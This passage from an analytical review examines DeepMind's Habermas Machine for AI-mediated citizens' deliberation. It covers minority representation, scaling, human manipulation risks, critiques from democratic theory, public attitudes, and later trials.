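A new rule would not fix errors that occur before the count. The machine's simulated election uses predicted rankings, so a veto is little help to a member whose preferences the reward model predicts wrongly. Tessler and colleagues warn that this may happen more often to people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. The crowd-sourced training sample also had too few people over 65, which matters because the assembly was recruited to match the population by age. The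 essay notes that the machine performed about equally well in the assembly as a whole, but calls for targeted tests on subgroups.

The drafts are another possible source of unfairness. Beyond avoiding exact duplicates, the machine did nothing to ensure that its 16 drafts covered the range of views. If all 16 lean towards the majority, the minority can only veto the worst of them. The essay concedes that designing the system to be fair is unlikely to guarantee fairness in any formal sense, and proposes showing participants the model's predictions so they can correct them.

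### Later work on minority views

Other researchers have tried to build fairness into how the statement is written. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, had a language model search for a statement a few words at a time, always favouring the continuation that best suited the least satisfied member. They tested this on three discussions from the Habermas Machine's dataset. Their score measures how improbable the statement is under a model that imitates the least satisfied member, and lower is better. Their best search method averaged 2.87, compared with 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine.

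The gap overstates the improvement because a language model, not people, did the scoring, and the search optimised for the same score used in the comparison. Blair and Larson also note that the original machine's statements came from a different model, which may explain part of its poor result. A version of the machine that used prompting instead of fine-tuning scored 9.67. Generating four statements and keeping the one with the best score achieved 6.35. The search still did better than this best-of-four method, so optimising directly for the least satisfied member seems promising, but the study does not show that real dissenters would prefer the results.

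Ordinary AI summaries tend to represent minority opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on large sets of opinions from people in the United States. For two of the questions, 1,000 participants each wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. A model trained on human judgements then scored how well the summaries represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions from self-described minorities scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on an open-ended question about how AI changes life. Splitting the opinions at random instead produced a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002.

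These models were general summarisers working with hundreds of opinions, and they had no vote or critique stage, so the results are weak evidence about the Habermas Machine in groups of five. They do suggest that language models do not treat minorities proportionally by default, and that the Habermas Machine's proportional treatment of them would need to be tested again in larger groups.

Hafid and colleagues looked for rules that pick a few representative opinions from a larger set, without any rewriting. They checked their results on the 174 groups of five from DeepMind's study. Another sign that these groups may not come from the assembly is that the example question, on lowering the voting age, was not among the assembly's nine questions.

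When the rules could pick only one opinion, choosing the most popular left the fewest people without an opinion they approved of. When they could pick two or more, popularity did worse than all the alternatives, including rules designed to represent every sufficiently large group that shares a view. However, that size requirement is demanding when there are only five people. With two picks, a group needs three members to qualify, and a minority of two qualifies only with three picks. A lone dissenter qualifies only if all five opinions are included. Hafid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs an algorithm to choose among five opinions in practice.

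## What the authors claim about real institutions, and the objections

Tessler and colleagues list formal citizens' assemblies, jury deliberation, contract talks, diplomatic negotiations and constitutional conventions as possible uses for the Habermas Machine. They think its main value is in making deliberation quick, fair and scalable, rather than in writing better statements than people can. The 2023 assembly was a research study, and no public body had to respond to its conclusions, so the claims about institutions rest partly on results and partly on argument.

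### Quick and fair, within limits

The machine wrote its statements within seconds, whereas the human mediators took several minutes. This saves useful time in a 15-minute round, but members spend most of the round writing, reading and ranking, which the machine does not shorten. The assembly took three hours rather than several weekends mainly because it had no expert briefings and no conversation, and an organiser who restored them would still need several weekends. Palomo Hernández similarly argues that the process is cheap partly because it leaves out important phases of deliberation.

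Tessler and colleagues base their claim of fairness on the equal votes in the simulated election and on the minority weights. The article's main text reports those weights only for the crowd-sourced cohorts.

The article acknowledges that the machine does not check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it, so ill-informed or harmful opinions can lead to an ill-informed or harmful group statement. Tessler and colleagues reply that other democratic processes share this weakness, since they too depend on what citizens bring to them. This is true, but an ordinary assembly has expert witnesses and facilitators who can catch a mistake. A false claim might also become more persuasive once it appears in a statement that a whole group seems to endorse. DeepMind screened the questions in advance as a safeguard, but this would not help with a question that a government needs answered.

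Tessler and colleagues also note that people who never meet miss non-verbal cues and the chance to form relationships. All participants lived in the UK. The researchers see no reason why the results should depend on that, but they did not test the machine elsewhere. They conclude that any real use should be part of a larger deliberative process, with participants selected to represent a balanced range of stakeholders.

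In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues say the machine's statements should be proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject, not binding policy. They suggest that a human facilitator could use the machine to produce a first draft and then edit it. They also suggest that some of the most practical early uses may be in universities, neighbourhood associations and school boards. Using the machine with a facilitator seems the easiest option to defend, because the group can still talk and a person remains answerable for the text.

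### From five people to a thousand

The study tested the machine only on groups of five or fewer. The assembly's 200 members worked in separate small groups, and the published procedure has no step for combining the groups' statements. Tessler and colleagues' claim to have shown AI mediation working "at scale" therefore applies to many small discussions.

The authors write that the method could "in theory" serve hundreds of people, because a newer model such as Gemini 1.5 can take in a thousand opinions at once. At the study's average of 65 words per opinion, that is about 65,000 words. But a model that can read a thousand opinions may still represent them badly, for instance by overlooking a view that only ten people hold.

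Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that the machine can scale, because they believe it needs a separately trained reward model for every participant. This seems to be a misreading, since the *Science* article describes a single reward model for all participants. For a group of 1,000, that model would have to score 16 drafts for each person, or make 16,000 predictions, which is not a serious obstacle. They also raise a harder question, which is how the quality of a statement changes as the number of opinions behind it grows.

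Tessler and colleagues raise the same worry in their 2026 essay, warning that a machine built to win endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements with little substance. They add that people would struggle to check such a statement. A member of a group of five can check a summary against the other four opinions, but few people will read a thousand opinions to find out whether the model invented some of them.

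They propose to solve this by merging statements in stages. A thousand residents would split into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. The tables would be grouped into ten clusters of ten, and the machine would look for agreement among the tables in each cluster, then among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level to see where a view had dropped out. Earlier work on summarising books took a similar approach, in which a model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries.

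Nobody has reported a test of this plan with the Habermas Machine. Even its first stage would use tables twice as large as the largest groups in the study. The essay does not specify who would rank and criticise the statements at the later stages, which matters because the critiques improved the statements in the original experiments.

Staged merging could also multiply the advantage of majorities. If each stage simply adopted the majority's view, six people could decide the statement of a table of ten, six such tables could decide the statement of a cluster of ten, and six such clusters could decide the final result. In the worst case, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people out of 1,000 would prevail over the other 784. The machine gives minorities some weight, so the real risk should be smaller, but small losses at each stage could still add up. A view held by one person at every table is especially at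 risk, since it might be left out of every table's statement even though 100 people share it.

### Insincere participants and real stakes

The machine treats the opinions people write as sincere. Participants in the experiments had little reason to misstate their views, since no policy depended on the result. In a real assembly on asylum, a member might write a more extreme opinion than they hold to pull the group statement in their direction, or criticise a statement they could accept in the hope of getting a better one.

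Tessler and colleagues treat manipulation as an open problem. The machine counts rankings rather than strength of feeling, which removes one reward for exaggeration, but it predicts those rankings from what people write, so a misleading opinion can still change the outcome. The system's complexity makes manipulation hard to plan, although people who used it repeatedly might learn what works. The essay calls for adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to manipulate the system, and for research on detecting insincere contributions.

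It also leaves open whether people would take part in good faith when a real policy was at stake, whether the machine could keep the public's trust during a political fight, and who should train and run it. These questions are especially relevant to contract talks and diplomatic negotiations, which the *Science* article lists as possible uses, because the parties have opposing interests and routinely conceal what they would accept.

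### Objections from democratic theory

Palomo Hernández mainly objects that participants never argue with one another. They cannot ask someone to explain a claim or defend their own view against a reply. In Palomo Hernández's view, a process without any exchange of arguments is not deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, makes a milder version of the criticism. It accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

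Tessler and colleagues reply that separating participants has benefits. People who write in private may be more willing to give their true opinion, and confident speakers cannot dominate. They also argue that a policy affects many people who have no part in discussing it, so including far more of them might justify some loss of personal contact. This second argument depends on the scaling that nobody has demonstrated. The first is better supported, but it supports including a private stage in an assembly, not dropping the conversation. Palomo Hernández's objection therefore counts against using the machine as a substitute for discussion, and much less against using it to draft a text after people have talked.

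The objection that an AI system set the agenda relies on the political scientist Robert Dahl's principle that the members of a democratic association must themselves control what it discusses. However, Palomo Hernández concedes that generating questions is not really part of the machine, and that participants could choose their own. Ordinary citizens' assemblies have a similar problem. Revel and Pénigaud observe that they depend on sponsors and organisers and tend to inherit questions that others have framed. The objection still applies to the procedure itself, which participants could not challenge, for example by deciding that a question needed face-to-face discussion.

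The machine's name is also disputed. According to Palomo Hernández, the claim that ideal deliberation will produce agreement misreads Habermas, who thought people must enter a discussion open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their will. Habermas did not think a good discussion must end in agreement, and he held that any result should stay open to challenge. Because the machine always returns a group statement, it seems to make agreement a required result of discussion rather than something people must be open to when they enter it.

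Tessler and colleagues answer that a statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that members may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". The 2026 essay gives a possible form for such a statement, in which the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y. This would help an assembly, which often needs to know exactly where its members differ. But DeepMind trained the machine to win endorsement, and the prison statement shows that its output can also favour one side. Palomo Hernández overstates the case in saying that the design excludes failure to agree, since members could give every statement a low rating. An assembly could make failure to agree more visible by letting members vote that no statement represents the group.

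Another objection, from Palomo Hernández, is that the machine applies a utilitarian standard of fairness. This mostly doesn't apply to the system DeepMind tested, because it is based on the 2022 predecessor, which combined the strength of people's predicted preferences, whereas the Habermas Machine combines rankings. The broader objection applies to both systems. They are designed to find the statement that best fits people's preferences, but deliberation is also supposed to help people work out what their preferences should be. The critique stage gives participants some opportunity to do this, though nobody is there to question them.

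### Technical answers to political problems

Even if the machine met all these objections, it might address the wrong problem. Palomo Hernández warns against "technological solutionism", the belief that political problems are technical faults that can be repaired. A faster mediator helps if democracy's trouble is that deliberation costs too much and involves too few people, but not if governments ignore what citizens recommend. Palomo Hernández adds that the machine deals only with individuals and leaves out the organised groups that connect small discussions to the wider public. A trade union can keep pressing a demand after a minister rejects it, but 200 people who have never met probably cannot.

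In the same issue of *Science*, Nyhan and Titiunik caution in *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024) that work on public opinion must not displace attention to institutions and elites. The assembly's results cannot answer this concern because they cover only what participants thought of the statements and the issues. To find out whether AI mediation improves decisions, researchers would have to use it in a body with some power and track what happened to that body's recommendations.

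Palomo Hernández is also suspicious of Google's motives, because a socially useful application makes AI look less risky, which could benefit the company by weakening demands for regulation. This is a reason for independent testing, but not evidence that the results are wrong. DeepMind has published the questions and participants' data, so outsiders can check at least part of the work. A public body would still have to decide whether a company with interests in many policy areas should run the system that summarises citizens' views on those areas.

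### What a machine can say about the collective will

Revel and Pénigaud ask what standing a machine's statement should have, even if the machine works well. Their answer begins with the claim that a group has no single will for a procedure to discover. They illustrate it with seven voters and three options. Four voters rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, A gets 8 points and B gets 9, so B wins. The voters have not changed their minds, and both rules are reasonable. (The Habermas Machine's Schulze method would choose A, which beats each rival by 4 to 3.)

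The way people express their preferences can also change the result. A secret ballot protects them from pressure, while an open vote makes them answerable for their choice. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that polls, elections and AI statements are all partial representations of the public. Some can be better than others, but none is the will of the people itself. A government that claimed to have captured that will exactly could dismiss its opponents as working against what they themselves want.

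Revel and Pénigaud therefore think that AI statements should help people find a direction, like a compass, but should never bind anyone. Citizens can see how a vote count treats them equally, but not whether a language model does. A model also cannot take responsibility for a decision the way an elected official can. And if people came to regard the system as wiser than themselves, they might stop challenging it. So Revel and Pénigaud would use such tools in the informal public debate before a decision, where the tools could reveal overlooked common ground, and leave the decision to institutions that must justify it.

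This agrees with the limit that Tessler and colleagues set in 2026, though that limit may be harder to keep to in practice. A statement endorsed by a representative assembly will carry political weight whatever its formal status, and a minister who already favours a policy could cite it as proof of public support. Revel and Pénigaud list justifying decisions after the fact among the misuses they fear.

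### Would people take part?

Many people seem to find AI-supported deliberation unattractive before they have tried it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, using quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or recruiting a balanced group. Three of the tasks, chosen at random, were described as done by AI and the other three as done by humans. When AI did the work, respondents were less interested in joining and expected a lower-quality deliberation.

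The penalty was smaller among people who thought AI benefits society or who tended to attribute human qualities to it, and larger among those who saw AI as risky. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide, because it does not follow the familiar gaps in participation between social groups.

Such a divide could skew the membership of a citizens' assembly. Revel and Pénigaud report that typically only 8% to 13% of the people invited to an assembly accept. If people who distrust AI decline more often, organisers can fill every quota for age and ethnicity and still end up with members who are unusually comfortable with AI. They could reduce this problem by also setting quotas for attitudes to AI.

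People who have taken part in AI-supported deliberation are more positive. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Stanford's online deliberation platform, where participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. In DeepMind's own surveys, participants often said they liked the process and learned about other views. Experience may make people more positive, but these participants had also agreed to join. The German respondents were reacting to short descriptions, and some might have changed their minds after a session.

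### Later trials and use in practice

More recent research has tried using AI to prepare people for a discussion instead of replacing it. The October 2026 trial by Li and colleagues compared three activities in the minutes before a live text discussion of a US policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid. Some participants talked to the reflective chatbot, which asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

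A language model scored the chats for qualities such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and seeking consensus. Discussions held after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those held after the video. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Writing without AI produced no detectable improvement.

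The same model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may have been biased towards the style of reasoning the chatbot encouraged. Li and colleagues found that the scores agreed well with those of a second model and with human judgements of 108 messages, which makes this bias less worrying. Most of the chatbot's advantage in empathy and understanding of opponents faded after the discussion, apparently because the other groups caught up by talking.

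In the trial, groups that had watched the video and had no AI help still moved closer together when they talked. The gap between their most extreme members shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 points in the chatbot groups. Conversation may therefore achieve some of what the *Science* article credits to mediation, even though just reading opinions did not in DeepMind's control experiment. However, the two studies differ in their topics, countries and measures.

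The other result concerns whether private reflection could explain some of the assembly's shifts in opinion. In the trial, 23% of those who wrote alone changed their rating before the discussion, only slightly more than the 17% who did so after the video. This makes private writing a somewhat less likely explanation for large shifts, but assembly members wrote for longer and also read group statements.

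Governments and international bodies have used simpler tools for finding common ground. Revel and Pénigaud describe how Taiwan gathered views on regulating Uber with Pol.is, a platform where people submit short opinions and vote on each other's. The United Nations has used a similar system, Remesh, in peacebuilding. These are consultations rather than citizens' assemblies, and Pol.is highlights statements participants have written rather than composing its own. No documented use of the Habermas Machine or a comparable tool in an official citizens' assembly in 2025 or 2026 has been found.
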